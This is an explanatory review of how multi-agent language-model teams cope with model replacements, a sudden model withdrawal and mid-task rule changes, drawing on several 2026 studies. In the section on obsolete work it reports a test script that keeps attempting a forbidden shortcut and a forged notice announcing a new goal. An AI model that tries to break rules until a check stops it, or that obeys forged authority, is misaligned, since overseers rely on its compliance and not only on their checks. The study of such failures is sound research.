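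After several substitutions, the history contains work by several models. Choi and colleagues propose summarising only the parts a weaker model wrote when a stronger one takes over, and passing everything on unchanged when a weaker one takes over. With three switches per task sequence, this beat passing on the full history in all 16 combinations of task, model pair and starting model. The average lead was about ten points when the weaker model went first and three when the stronger one did. Summarising everything at each switch to the stronger model did nearly as well in many cases, so a team could start with that and try tracking which model wrote each part later.

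In a team, the new model also reads messages from other agents, which may still run the old model. Even if the new model starts with an empty history, it could pick up the old model's habits from these messages, but neither study tests this.

### Teams that exchange internal representations

Any language model can read text, so the other agents can at least read messages from a new model. In some experimental teams, agents instead send each other internal representations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes words. This saves the time needed to write and reread messages. But each model represents information in its own way, so these teams need a small trained converter, called an interface, between sender and receiver.

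*LatBridge* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) first tested replacing the sender's model in an existing design without changing the interface. On mathematics problems, a receiver running Qwen2.5-0.5B was right 12.0% of the time with the original sender, 0.5% with no message and 0.67% with the new sender. For a receiver running Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 5.0%, 0% and 0.5%. The old interface thus preserved between 1.5% and 10% of the benefit of communicating. On a household task, it preserved none. The agents were still running and sending messages, so a check for crashed agents would not have detected the problem.

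Their remedy puts a fixed model, the Bridge, between every sender and receiver. Each agent model needs one interface into the Bridge and one out of it, so five models need ten interfaces. Connecting them directly would take 20, one for each ordered pair. When a sender changes, the team trains or retrieves one interface for the new sender and keeps the receiver's.

With matching interfaces, small models averaged 14.8% on the mathematics problems and 27.3% on choosing the next household action. The sender seems to contribute, since accuracy varied with the sending model and fell when the researchers removed the sender's interface. But the scores do not measure the sender's contribution alone, because the Bridge also receives a prompt about the task, and the comparison without communication removes the Bridge's output as well.

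A faster version scored 50.5% on mathematics with larger models, compared with 28.7% for the basic version. It does this by building the receiver's input directly from the task prompt, without the sender. Its scores are the same whichever model sends, as expected if no message passes between the agents, so its results are not evidence that communication survives a replacement.

The experiments test one link between two agents at a time, and replacing the Bridge model could make every interface useless. A team that expects frequent model changes has good reason to keep its agents communicating in text, which people can also inspect when something goes wrong.

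### What mixed models gain

If every agent runs the same model, they share its weaknesses, and one outage can stop them all, however many spares the team has. If five agents vote and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% when they all make the same errors. The accuracy of a team that uses different models is probably somewhere in between.

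Agents that run on different models can also misread each other's messages. Suppose each handoff between different models has a 3% chance of a serious misreading. In a chain of five agents with five different models, all four handoffs succeed only 89% of the time. If the chain uses two models and switches between them only once, the figure is 97%. Mixing models therefore makes more sense where agents work in parallel and a program compares their answers than where each step builds on the last.

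In *AgentFugue*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the favourable case. Several agents searched the web for the answer to the same difficult question, and a separate model wrote short notes on what each had found or ruled out. The other agents could read these notes and request details. The researchers began with one agent running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, then added agents running DeepSeek-v4-Flash, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5.

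In the full team, every model was more accurate than it had been alone. The weaker ones gained more than ten points and the strongest, Kimi, gained a few. The agents consulted the notes several times as often as in teams of identical agents, and agreement between different models was a better sign that an answer was right than agreement between identical ones. Qwen's accuracy stalled when GLM, a model of similar ability, joined and the notes filled with uncertain guesses. It rose again when Kimi joined.

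Some of this gain comes from using stronger models rather than from mixing different ones, because every model the researchers added was better than Qwen. Alone, Qwen answered 36.0% of the questions and Kimi 60.6%. Comparing the mixed team with four copies of Kimi would separate the two effects. The note-writing model may also have made the mixed team easier to manage, since all the agents read notes in one style. The models were in place from the start of each task, so the study shows how a mixed team performs once it is running but not what happens when one model replaces another.

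A team may also fail to benefit from a stronger new model. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams that organised themselves did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member could have done, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did so more. The same tendency protected them against a member that argued for wrong answers. If a company upgrades one of five debating agents and sees no improvement, the new model may be giving better answers that the team doesn't adopt.

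### A withdrawal with hours of notice

A company can usually choose when to change models, but in June 2026 users of two leading models could not. On June 12, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, so Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the shutdown was worldwide.

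AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the order arrived on a Friday afternoon and the models were offline by that night. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fable 5 became widely available again, but AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 returned only for a group of US organisations that the government had approved.

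The case shows that a supplier can withdraw two models on the same day, with too little notice to replace them gradually. A team that mixed Fable 5 with Mythos 5 would have lost both. Neither AP nor Xinhua describes what happened to agents running on these models, so the case doesn't show how well teams coped.

A second supplier helps only if its models are available when the team needs them. Before the restrictions on Anthropic ended, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the government. A model already in use is therefore a safer fallback than one about to come out.

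### Replacing models in stages

No study has tested a complete procedure for replacing models in a working team. The steps below combine the findings above with common-sense precautions, and a team should adjust them based on its own results.

1. Record the exact version and settings of the old model and keep it available. Choose a fallback from another supplier and confirm that the team has access to it.
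2. Match the settings that other agents depend on, including the system prompt, the reasoning mode and the format of tool calls. Have an ordinary program check each message for required fields and unambiguous dates.
3. Give the new model a few hundred saved situations from the role and compare its output with the old model's, without passing it to the team. Rewrite the instructions where the two models read them differently. If the team can train the new model, it can also try aligning it with the old one.
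4. Decide what the newcomer inherits. For a stronger model, start with the files and a short summary of facts, decisions and unfinished actions. For a weaker one, start with the full history. Test the alternative on a sample of tasks in both cases.
5. Replace the model behind one ordinary agent between two tasks. Restart a similar agent with its old model at the same point as a control.
6. Continue with a few more ordinary agents, then a quarter of them, then the rest. Measure the half-replaced team separately, because it has the most links between different models.
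7. Replace the key roles one at a time, leaving the coordinator until last. Save its plan first, and do not change it while assignments are outstanding.
8. Keep the old model ready until the new team has finished at least one complete job. Then rehearse an emergency by switching every agent to the fallback at once, in the middle of a task.

Each stage also needs a rule for when to restore the old model. If the old team fails 5% of its tasks, the tester could switch back after four failures in the first 20 tasks. This rule would reject a harmless replacement less than 2% of the time, but would catch a rise in the failure rate to 20% only 59% of the time. Waiting for six failures in 40 tasks keeps false alarms below 2% and catches the same rise 84% of the time.

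## Changing rules and priorities while work is under way

A new rule can change what every agent should be working on, while replacing a model changes only how one agent works. The remedies for a lost agent do little to help with a rule change, because a spare agent that starts from the team's saved files also starts from the old rule.

### One regulation and five agents

In the earlier example, a new regulation cuts the time for reporting a data breach from 72 hours to 24 when the compliance report is half finished. Suppose the new limit applies from 1 July and the company's legal department notifies the coordinator. The report will be right only if the team gets through six steps:

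1. Every agent whose work depends on the limit receives the notice.
2. It checks that the sender has the authority to change the rule. The legal department does, but a sentence in a supplier's document does not.
3. It changes its own plan.
4. It tells any colleague that may not have received the notice.
5. It stops work that the change has made useless, including work it has assigned to others.
6. It keeps the obligations that still hold.

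| Agent | Has to change | Can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | the plan, the final checklist and any assignment that mentions 72 hours | the deadline and the other assignments |
| Rules agent | the entry on reporting breaches | the rest of the list |
| Records agent | the reporting times, if it noted only dates | the list of incidents |
| Comparison agent | the verdict on each breach since 1 July | the verdicts on earlier breaches and on other rules |
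| Writing agent | every paragraph that relies on a changed verdict | the other paragraphs, and the ban on customers' names |

The change creates work as well as cancelling it. Dates alone are enough to decide many cases under a 72-hour limit but far fewer under a 24-hour one, so the records agent may have to return to a log it had finished with. The old limit still applies to breaches before 1 July, so an agent that replaces every "72" with "24" will wrongly mark lawful reports as late.

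A crash can also undo the change. If the comparison agent restarts from a checkpoint saved before the notice arrived, it goes back to the 72-hour limit. The new limit therefore belongs in the rule file that the software loads at every start, as well as in a message.

### Six kinds of change in a simulated relief operation

Dochkina changed a team's priorities during its work but did not report the result separately. The most detailed evidence therefore comes from *When the Plan Changes*, in which Kim and colleagues simulate the fictional relief operation mentioned earlier. Most of the simulated agents are simple scripts, so the results show which ways of spreading news can work, but not how often language models would use them.

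Three agents each have a repair job of eight work units, a delivery job of two units, and a standing obligation, usually of one unit, that applies whatever the goal is. Each agent makes one decision per round. The change comes in round 3 or 4, and messages take one, two or three rounds to arrive. These six combinations of timing, applied to six kinds of change, give 36 cases. The team completes a case if, by the deadline, it finishes the standing obligations and everything the final authorised goal requires.

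After an agent receives a notice, it still has to adopt the new goal before its plan changes. It can also acknowledge the notice or relay it to a colleague. Each of these actions takes a turn that the agent could have spent working.

The researchers compared two scripted protocols. In the serial protocol, an agent acknowledges the notice, adopts the new goal and relays the notice to each colleague before getting on with the work. In the efficient protocol, the first agent to receive the notice relays it to everyone before doing anything else. The others do not send it back unless they know the first agent has left, and they put work ahead of acknowledgments.

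| Kind of change | What happens | Serial, 18 rounds | Serial, 36 rounds | Efficient, 18 rounds | Efficient, 36 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | delivery replaces repair, and only one agent receives the notice | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Retained constraint | the goal changes while larger standing obligations are unfinished | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Condition | the usual route closes, but the goal stays the same | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
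| False authority | a forged notice announces a new goal | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Membership | the goal changes, one agent joins and another leaves | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Partition | the goal changes while one agent is cut off | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Total | | 24 of 36 | 34 of 36 | 35 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

The totals overstate how well the serial protocol handles changed goals, because they include 12 condition and false-authority cases in which the authorised goal never changes. In the other 24 cases, the serial protocol succeeded 12 times by the short deadline and 22 times by the long one, compared with 23 and 24 for the efficient protocol. When Kim and colleagues switched off either relaying or adoption in the efficient protocol, it completed only 12 of the 36 cases even by the long deadline, the same as the number of cases with no new goal.

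Most of the serial protocol's failures came from a lack of time, and doubling the deadline turned ten of these failures into successes. In the slowest replacement case, the agents spent four turns relaying information that the recipients already had.

More time could not fix the last two, both of them membership cases. In this group, the only informed agent can leave before it tells the others. In one example, the company's equivalent of the legal department issues the new goal in round 3, the notice takes three rounds to arrive, and the recipient leaves in round 8. The recipient has about two turns, enough to acknowledge the notice and adopt the goal but not to relay it. The other two agents stay until the end but never learn of the new goal. In the record, one of the three agents adopted the goal and none worked on it.

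The efficient protocol avoids this by relaying first. It also benefits because the simulation's message system delivers every notice it accepts, even if the sender has gone, and because a central register lets a remaining agent take over a departed agent's jobs. A team without a lasting message queue and a shared task list might do worse with the same protocol.

### Informed and uninformed obsolete work

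Obsolete work is work towards a goal that no longer applies. Kim and colleagues call it informed if the agent had already received a verified, authorised notice of the new goal, and uninformed if it had not. Better delivery of notices will reduce uninformed obsolete work, but an agent that carries on after receiving one needs clearer instructions, or software that stops it.

The researchers wrote four faulty scripts to see whether they could use their measures to distinguish the causes. The table gives the results for the short deadline.

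| Script | Cases completed | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Serial protocol | 24 of 36 | |
| Acknowledges notices but neither adopts nor relays them | 12 of 36 | 89 instances of informed obsolete work |
| Adopts the new goal but does not relay it | 12 of 36 | 375 instances of uninformed obsolete work |
| Also believes unverified notices | 18 of 36 | 18 adoptions of a forged goal |
| Keeps trying a forbidden shortcut | 0 of 36 | 1,533 attempts, all of which the simulator blocked |

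Two scripts completed 12 cases each and failed for different reasons. The simulator stopped the last script every time it tried to break the rule, so a test that counted only actual violations would have rated the script perfectly safe.

Counting acknowledgments does not help much either. The researchers built three runs that are identical in a summary of success, finished jobs and acknowledgments. In each, the team failed, finished no required jobs and had one agent that acknowledged the notice. In the first run, that agent then did obsolete work. In the second, a colleague that had never received the notice did the obsolete work. In the third, an agent tried the forbidden shortcut.

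Agents may also learn of a change by watching a partner rather than from a notice. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that keep following outdated plans long after a partner has visibly changed course. The researchers measure a "belief-action gap", the share of decisions in which an agent judges its partner correctly but still acts in a way that doesn't fit the partner's work. Their remedy interrupts an agent to replan only when its partner's actions contradict its expectations, rather than at every step.

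### A language model in the relief operation

Kim and colleagues also gave all three roles to Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model. It failed every run with a new goal and every run in which nothing changed, so its failures can't be attributed to the new goal. In the unchanged task, the agents finished 15 of 18 required jobs across three runs and made 78 attempts to work on jobs that were already complete or belonged to another agent. The agents took identical steps in all three runs, so the runs amount to one observation.

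Separate checks help explain what went wrong. When the instructions named the step to take, the model correctly acknowledged, adopted, relayed or rejected a notice in all 12 trials. When they asked it to acknowledge, adopt and relay a notice in order, in all three trials it acknowledged the notice three times and never moved on to adopting or relaying it. The model also never adopted a forged goal, but this does not show good judgement, because it never adopted the genuine one either.

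The researchers then added software that listed each agent's jobs and hid pointless choices, such as working on a finished job. With this help, the team completed the unchanged tasks. In a trial with a changing goal, however, the model started on its own deliveries before it had sent the notice to both colleagues. The researchers therefore added a guard that withholds an agent's own work until the agent has submitted the notice to every colleague. The model still has to choose to send the notice, because the guard does not send it automatically.

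In four new settings, with one language-model agent and two scripted colleagues, the guarded version completed all four, and the same version without the guard completed one. Adding a general reminder to coordinate, or advice about routes, led to no completions. Four settings are very few, and results with and without the guard differed in only three of them, which gives a p-value of 0.25 on the exact test described earlier.

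The traces are stronger evidence for the result than the count is. In one setting, the unguarded agent sent its first notice in round 8, a round earlier than the guarded one, but one colleague never received the news and the team failed. Comparing only when the first notices were sent would have favoured the worse version. Designers have good reason to put notices ahead of other work, though having a program send them would be even safer.

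### When a user changes the request

Single-agent tests don't measure how well agents tell each other about a change, but they show how well a model handles a change once it learns of it.

A generous definition of recovery can inflate the results, as an early example shows. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested customer-service agents whose simulated users changed goals during the conversation. It counts a change as "recovered" if the agent acknowledges the new goal and does not hand the user over to a human, even if the agent never achieves the goal. On a new set of airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92% of changes by this definition and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79%, yet Claude scored higher on the tasks themselves, 70% to 60%. Both models are long out of date, but the definition would mislead with any model.

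In *DynaRev*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five current models on 181 web tasks, such as finding a flight, and revised the request when the agent reached a set stage. The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, met every requirement in 43% of tasks. The agents reacted suitably to 67–69% of the revisions they received, but a suitable first reaction was only weakly related to the outcome. DeepSeek satisfied 68% of a revision's requirements after a suitable first reaction and 64% after an unsuitable one.

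On 30 tasks, the researchers compared requirements that arrived in stages with the same requirements given at the start. Across all models, the staged version scored better in 32% of the comparisons, worse in 28% and the same in the rest, so the low success rates are not evidence that revisions caused most of the failures. But these revisions only added requirements. Withdrawn or replaced requirements could be harder, because the agent also has to discard something.

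In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned 125 tasks, including programming, mathematics and database queries, into conversations in which a user replaces some requirements and withdraws others. In the hardest version, the share of fully correct answers was 34 to 45 percentage points lower than when the user gave the final request at once. All eight models did worse. The length of the conversation alone does not explain the loss. In a separate comparison, the average score was 0.78 for a single request, 0.73 for a conversation of matched length without revisions and 0.47 with revisions.

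Both studies suggest giving the agent a clean statement of the current requirements. *DynaRev* combined the original request and its revisions into one set of instructions and let the agent continue from where it was. With DeepSeek, the average share of requirements met rose from 0.65 to 0.72, and the agent needed fewer steps. Resetting the browser as well lowered the share to 0.53, because the agent lost its progress and had to repeat work.

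Zhang, Cao and colleagues had a second model keep a list of the requirements still in force. This raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.47, while two ordinary methods of shortening the conversation made little difference. A perfect list raised it to 0.55, well below 0.78, so old requirements in the conversation can interfere even when the agent has the right ones too. The list may not be essential, since recapping the conversation with a similar budget did about as well. In a separate test with live tools, restating the final request eliminated the average loss from revisions.

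For the compliance team, this means sending each agent the complete current rule on reporting breaches, with its dates, not just the words "now 24 hours". Each agent should keep any files that are still valid.

### When no one announces the change

Some rules change without notice. A regulator might begin to reject a kind of evidence it used to accept, and the team would find out only from the rejections. Two benchmarks test whether a single agent notices this kind of change, not whether it obeys a new instruction.

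Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaExploreBench*, gave agents a series of cases in fields such as finance and healthcare. A hidden rule determined which of four actions was best, and the agents could try out cases of their own to discover it. Partway through, the rule changed so that one relevant factor was replaced by another and the effect of a third was reversed. Scores ran from zero for random choices to 100 for perfect ones.

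Six of the eight models did clearly better than chance before the change. In the first batch of cases after it, their scores fell by an average of 26.9 points. In the last two batches, all six were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier levels. The average excludes the other two models because they started too close to chance to fall much, and including them would have made the drop look smaller.

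Agents found it harder to revise what they had learned about a factor than to spot a new one. In 17.7% of episodes, they noticed that one factor had replaced another but missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in 4.1%. In more than a third of the relevant episodes, they described the rule identically before and after the change. Making the agents try more cases raised the average number of distinct trials from 34 to 54, but scores fell slightly.

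Some models did better in an auction game in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026). A language-model merchant competed with three scripted rivals for 24 customers, and after round 30 half of the customers swapped two of their preferences without warning. The paper's main text reports that the best models recovered fully within 10 to 15 rounds, but in its detailed figures only two of the seven models listed regained their earlier average win rate by the end.

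| Model | Final win rate compared with its level before the change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | −19.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 earned the most profit over the whole game but did not regain its earlier win rate after the change. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had improved fastest before the change and had the largest losses after it.

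The two benchmarks used different models and scores, but the auction probably also made recovery easier. The merchant learned the winning offer after every sale and had at least 40 rounds to adjust to each customer's new preferences. In *AdaExploreBench*, the software removed past cases from the agent's view, and leaving them visible raised the average score by 9.4 points. Agents seem to do better when they get evidence without having to look for it.

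Ahmed and colleagues found that the models' notes in the auction mentioned losses within a few rounds, so noticing a problem was not the main difficulty. The models that failed to recover settled on one new explanation and kept adjusting it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a list of offers for each customer under the heading "ABSOLUTELY IDENTICAL, DO NOT CHANGE", whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro kept much shorter notes. The researchers interpreted these notes qualitatively, and other differences between the models could explain the results. Even so, it is worth checking the standing instructions an agent has written for itself whenever a rule changes, because an official notice does not delete them.

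### An owner for the new rule

In a team, an agent may understand the new rule and still treat it as someone else's job. Srinivasan and colleagues studied this problem with their project manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the researchers looked at which goal went unmet.

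Teams usually gave up more safety than a single agent with the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Better models did not consistently have smaller or larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

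Much of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task came from testing the finished program, discovering that it missed patients and fixing it. Teams were less likely to do these things because each programmer concentrated on its own part. Across models, the advantage was about 24 points, but it shrank to 4 after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. A language model labelled the behaviours from transcripts, and the analysis is statistical, so it supports this explanation without proving it.

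The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one programmer the safety lead, with the right to change any file. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team, compared with 26 for the lead alone and 15 for the document alone. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work.

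The study covers only Claude models, and every instruction was in place from the start, so it did not test a change in the middle of a task. The same problem could easily arise after such a change. The comparison agent might correct its verdicts while the writing agent leaves an old paragraph in place, and neither would regard the contradiction as its own to fix. An owner agent with the right to reopen any part of the report could fix it. Losing that agent would also hurt the team, so it needs a standby, as the coordinator does.

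### Issuing a change and checking that it took effect

No published test covers a complete procedure for changing a team's rules. The steps below draw on the results above and add ordinary precautions.

1. Write one numbered version of the rules. It should state the new rule in full, the date from which it applies, the work it makes invalid and the obligations that remain.
2. Publish it through a channel that a program can verify. Agents should treat a rule change in any other document as information, never as an instruction.
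3. Name an owner, with the right to edit every part of the work and reopen finished tasks.
4. Hold back actions that the team cannot undo, such as submitting the report.
5. Put the new version in the rule file and the shared record before notifying anyone, so that an agent that restarts will load it.
6. Have a program send the notice directly to every agent, log each delivery and try again if one fails. If agents have to relay the notice themselves, they should verify it, relay it, change their plans and only then continue working.
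7. Cancel the affected tasks in the shared record and issue new ones. Let agents keep their valid files, but have them delete the old rule from their notes and plans.
8. Label each result with the version of the rules behind it. A program can then reject outdated results, just as agents can ignore orders that carry an old coordinator's term number.
9. Release the held actions when the owner has checked the finished work, not when every agent has replied "Understood".

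Checking the work requires cases where the old and new rules give different results. Suppose the report covers 60 breaches, including only three since 1 July that the company reported after more than 24 hours but within 72. A team that ignores the change will still judge the other 57 correctly, or 95%. Zhang, Cao and colleagues dealt with the same problem by keeping a withdrawn requirement in their test only if obeying it would change the grade.

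In a rehearsal, the tester can add ten invented breaches that the company reported after 40 hours, five from before 1 July and five from after. A team that ignores the new rule will mark all ten as compliant, and a team that applies it to everything will mark all ten as violations. Both teams get five right, so the tester should score the earlier and later breaches separately to see which mistake a team made. A few records with customers' names would test whether the team still keeps the names out of the report.

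The traces then show where any failure began. In this invented example, times are in minutes after the company issued the change.

| Agent | Received the notice | First step under the new rule | Obsolete steps before receipt | Obsolete steps after receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules agent | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Records agent | 2 | 30 | 1 | 9 |
| Comparison agent | never | never | 14 | none possible |
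| Writing agent | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The median delay between receiving the notice and acting on it is two minutes, but this excludes the agent that never responded. Kim and colleagues therefore also report how many agents should have responded, how many did, and why the others did not. In this case, there was a problem delivering the notice to the comparison agent, while the records agent received it but continued its work unchanged.

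The time of the first correct step doesn't show whether later steps are correct. An agent can apply the 24-hour limit once and later return to 72, especially if it restarts or rereads an old note. The tester should repeat the check on the finished report and compare its score with that of a report from a team that had the new rule from the start. It also helps to issue the change at different points in the job, because there is little to undo before the team starts its comparison, but one new number can affect the work of all five agents once the writing agent has finished.

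## Checking a published claim of rapid recovery

Dochkina reports that a team of 32 agents recovered within one iteration after losing a random agent, after losing a hub, and after a quarter of its agents were switched to a new model. If this held in general, teams would need few of the spares, standby coordinators and staged replacements described so far. But the paper barely describes how she measured recovery, and its other results suggest that these changes may not have hurt the team's performance in the first place.

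### The experiment behind the claim

The test of disturbances is a small part of a study by Dochkina, which was mainly meant to find out how much freedom agents should have to organise themselves. In February and March 2026, Dochkina ran more than 25,000 tasks with eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were synthetic business problems at four levels of difficulty, from a security review of one software interface to a dispute over resources between a chief executive, a finance chief and a legal department. An AI judge rated each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the sum of the four ratings divided by 16, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1.

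She compared four ways of coordinating in detail. The scores below come from a pilot with eight agents running GPT-4.1 mini.

| Method | How it works | Quality | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | one agent assigns the roles and the others work in parallel | 0.640 | 0.774 |
| Sequential | agents take turns in a fixed order, see all finished work and choose their own roles | 0.724 | 0.829 |
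| Broadcast | all agents announce the role they intend to take, then all decide | 0.510 | 0.580 |
| Shared | agents see who did what on earlier tasks and decide at the same time | 0.503 | 0.589 |

In teams of 16 agents, the sequential method also beat the coordinator by 12% to 14% with each of three stronger models, and Dochkina recommends it.

Her "shock" test, however, covers three other methods. In the Mean-Field Game, agents have fixed roles and coordinate at the level of the whole group. In the Sparse Graph, they coordinate along the links of a given communication pattern. In the Spectral Hierarchy, each agent builds a skill profile, the system assigns subtasks by competence, and a hierarchy can emerge from the agents' contributions. The test used 32 agents in a complete graph, probably running GPT-4.1 mini, the model used in the series of experiments that included shock scenarios.

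Dochkina reports that "quality recovers within 1 iteration" after each of the three disturbances. Dochkina also gives each method a Resilience Index, which is 0.959 for the Spectral Hierarchy, 0.919 for the Sparse Graph and 0.844 for the Mean-Field Game.

### What the figures leave out

Dochkina gives no formula for the Resilience Index, although she gives one, with its weights, for another combined score, the Balance Index. Without a formula and a time window, a score of 0.959 could result from a mild disturbance or a severe one. If the score measures only the performance retained on the disturbed task, quality fell by about 4%. If it is an average over ten tasks and only the first was affected, quality on that task fell by 41%.

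The Spectral Hierarchy also had "zero quality variance", which is hard to reconcile with a recovery. If the figure covers the tasks just after a disturbance, quality never changed, and retained performance would be 1 instead of 0.959. If it covers only undisturbed tasks, it doesn't measure resilience. Identical scores are surprising either way, because Dochkina set the models to vary their output from run to run. The judge may have given nearly every solution the same marks, or there may have been very few runs.

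The paper gives neither the size of the initial drop nor the number of shock runs. Dochkina counts more than 25,000 runs across 20,810 configurations, or about 1.2 runs per configuration, so the shock test may have had few repeats. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows how misleading few repeats can be by comparing three versions of a team that differ only in a label the software ignores. Their accuracy on mathematics questions differed by as much as 0.17 in single runs, but by at most 0.04 when averaged over three runs.

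Dochkina's teams were steadier than that, at least on the simplest problems, where quality in her teams of 64 agents had a standard deviation of 0.039. With that much variation, 60 runs per condition would be enough to detect a fall of 0.02, but three runs would reliably detect only a fall of about 0.09 or more.

The recovery time is also less precise than it looks. The paper's notation suggests that one iteration is one task. If the judge scored quality once per task, one iteration is the shortest recovery the test could register, and a team that collapsed briefly would get the same result as one whose quality never dropped. Starting fresh agents for each task would automatically produce a one-iteration recovery. The Spectral Hierarchy's skill profiles probably carried over between tasks, but the paper does not state whether a removed agent stayed out of later tasks.

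A separate measure, adaptation time, rises from 0.7 to 1.5 to 3.0 as teams grow, but the paper gives no unit. Dochkina also calls these figures a speed, and so concludes that larger teams recover faster. If they are times in iterations, larger teams recover more slowly, and the slowest took three iterations to adapt. If they are speeds, 3.0 could mean recovery in a third of an iteration, which a test that scores each task once could not detect.

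### Was there a drop to recover from?

Dochkina's scaling results give a good reason to doubt the claim. The first three columns of the table come from her tests of teams running GPT-4.1 mini with fixed roles. The last column is the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) divided by the number of agents.

| Agents | Quality | Tokens per task | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.954 | 3,164 | 396 |
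| 16 | 0.952 | 3,200 | 200 |
| 32 | 0.955 | 3,270 | 102 |
| 64 | 0.949 | 3,537 | 55 |

A team of eight did as well as a team of 32, so the larger team could apparently have started with 24 fewer agents and scored the same. Losing an agent midway can be worse than never having had it, but one ordinary agent in 32 probably did too little for its loss to noticeably affect the score.

The token counts support this. Dochkina's sequential teams of 16, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on harder tasks, used about 37,000 tokens per task, or 2,300 per agent. The team of 32 averaged 102 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. Either most agents contributed almost nothing, or the count does not cover the whole team's work. In another of her experiments, about 45% of the agents in teams of 256 opted out of the task, and removing one of those would have no effect.

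Quality was also close to its maximum. A score of 0.955 is 15.3 points out of 16, which leaves the judge little room to distinguish a good team from a slightly better one. AI judges are weakest at comparing agents of similar quality, according to *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026). *GAUGE* compared a judge's scores for customer-service agents with whether the agents had completed their tasks. When two agents' success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, the judge preferred the worse one in 31% of pairs, compared with fewer than 1% when the success rates were far apart.

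An AI judge can also understate large drops. When Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately degraded an agent, its success rate fell from 0.66 to 0.05, but the judge's score fell only from 0.54 to 0.21. Dochkina used a different judge and different tasks, so we cannot use these figures to correct hers, but they do mean that flat AI ratings are weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

A team may also keep its quality steady by doing more work. In *Holos* (2026), a system that replaces failed agents from a very large pool kept its success rate between 34.6% and 38.6% as failures became more common, while the average number of attempts rose from about one to six. Dochkina reports only quality for the shock test, so readers cannot tell whether recovery there also took more work.

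### Which hub, and which new model?

Every agent in a complete graph has the same number of links, so none is a hub by that measure. Rank does not identify a hub either, because Dochkina reports that the Spectral Hierarchy stayed one level deep at every team size. She may have removed the agent with the most work or the highest skill rating, but the paper gives no rule for choosing the hub.

The links may also have had different weights. Dochkina reports that a measure of how well the team was connected stayed at about 1.93 regardless of the team's size. This measure is usually the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, which equals the number of agents in a complete graph with links of weight 1. Her calculation must therefore have used other weights, another graph or another form of the measure. Unequal weights could make one agent more central than the rest, but the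 paper does not give the weights.

If the "hub" in the complete graph was in effect an ordinary agent, the two removals tested the same thing. The first series in Dochkina's study also included power-law networks, in which a few agents have very many links. Removing one of those agents would have been a better and much harder test.

The description of the model substitution has a similar gap. Dochkina changed the model for eight of the 32 agents, but the paper does not name the new model or describe how she chose the eight. The choice of model could matter a great deal. When she ran all 32 agents on the same model, quality was 0.978 with DeepSeek v3.2, 0.971 with GPT-4.1 mini, 0.689 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.357 with Gemini 3 Flash. Moving eight agents from GPT-4.1 mini to DeepSeek might make no visible difference, but moving them to Gemini would be a serious test.

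The paper lists regulatory and priority shifts as disturbances, but its shock results don't include them. It therefore provides no evidence on whether a team recovers from a change of rules.

### A different method and a different number

The 0.959 index is for the Spectral Hierarchy. A reader could easily take it as support for the sequential method, since Dochkina recommends that method and describes the paper's systems as self-organising. The only resilience figure for the sequential method is 0.829, from the pilot with eight agents. Dochkina does not explain how she calculated that figure, which disturbances it covers or whether it is the same measure as the index.

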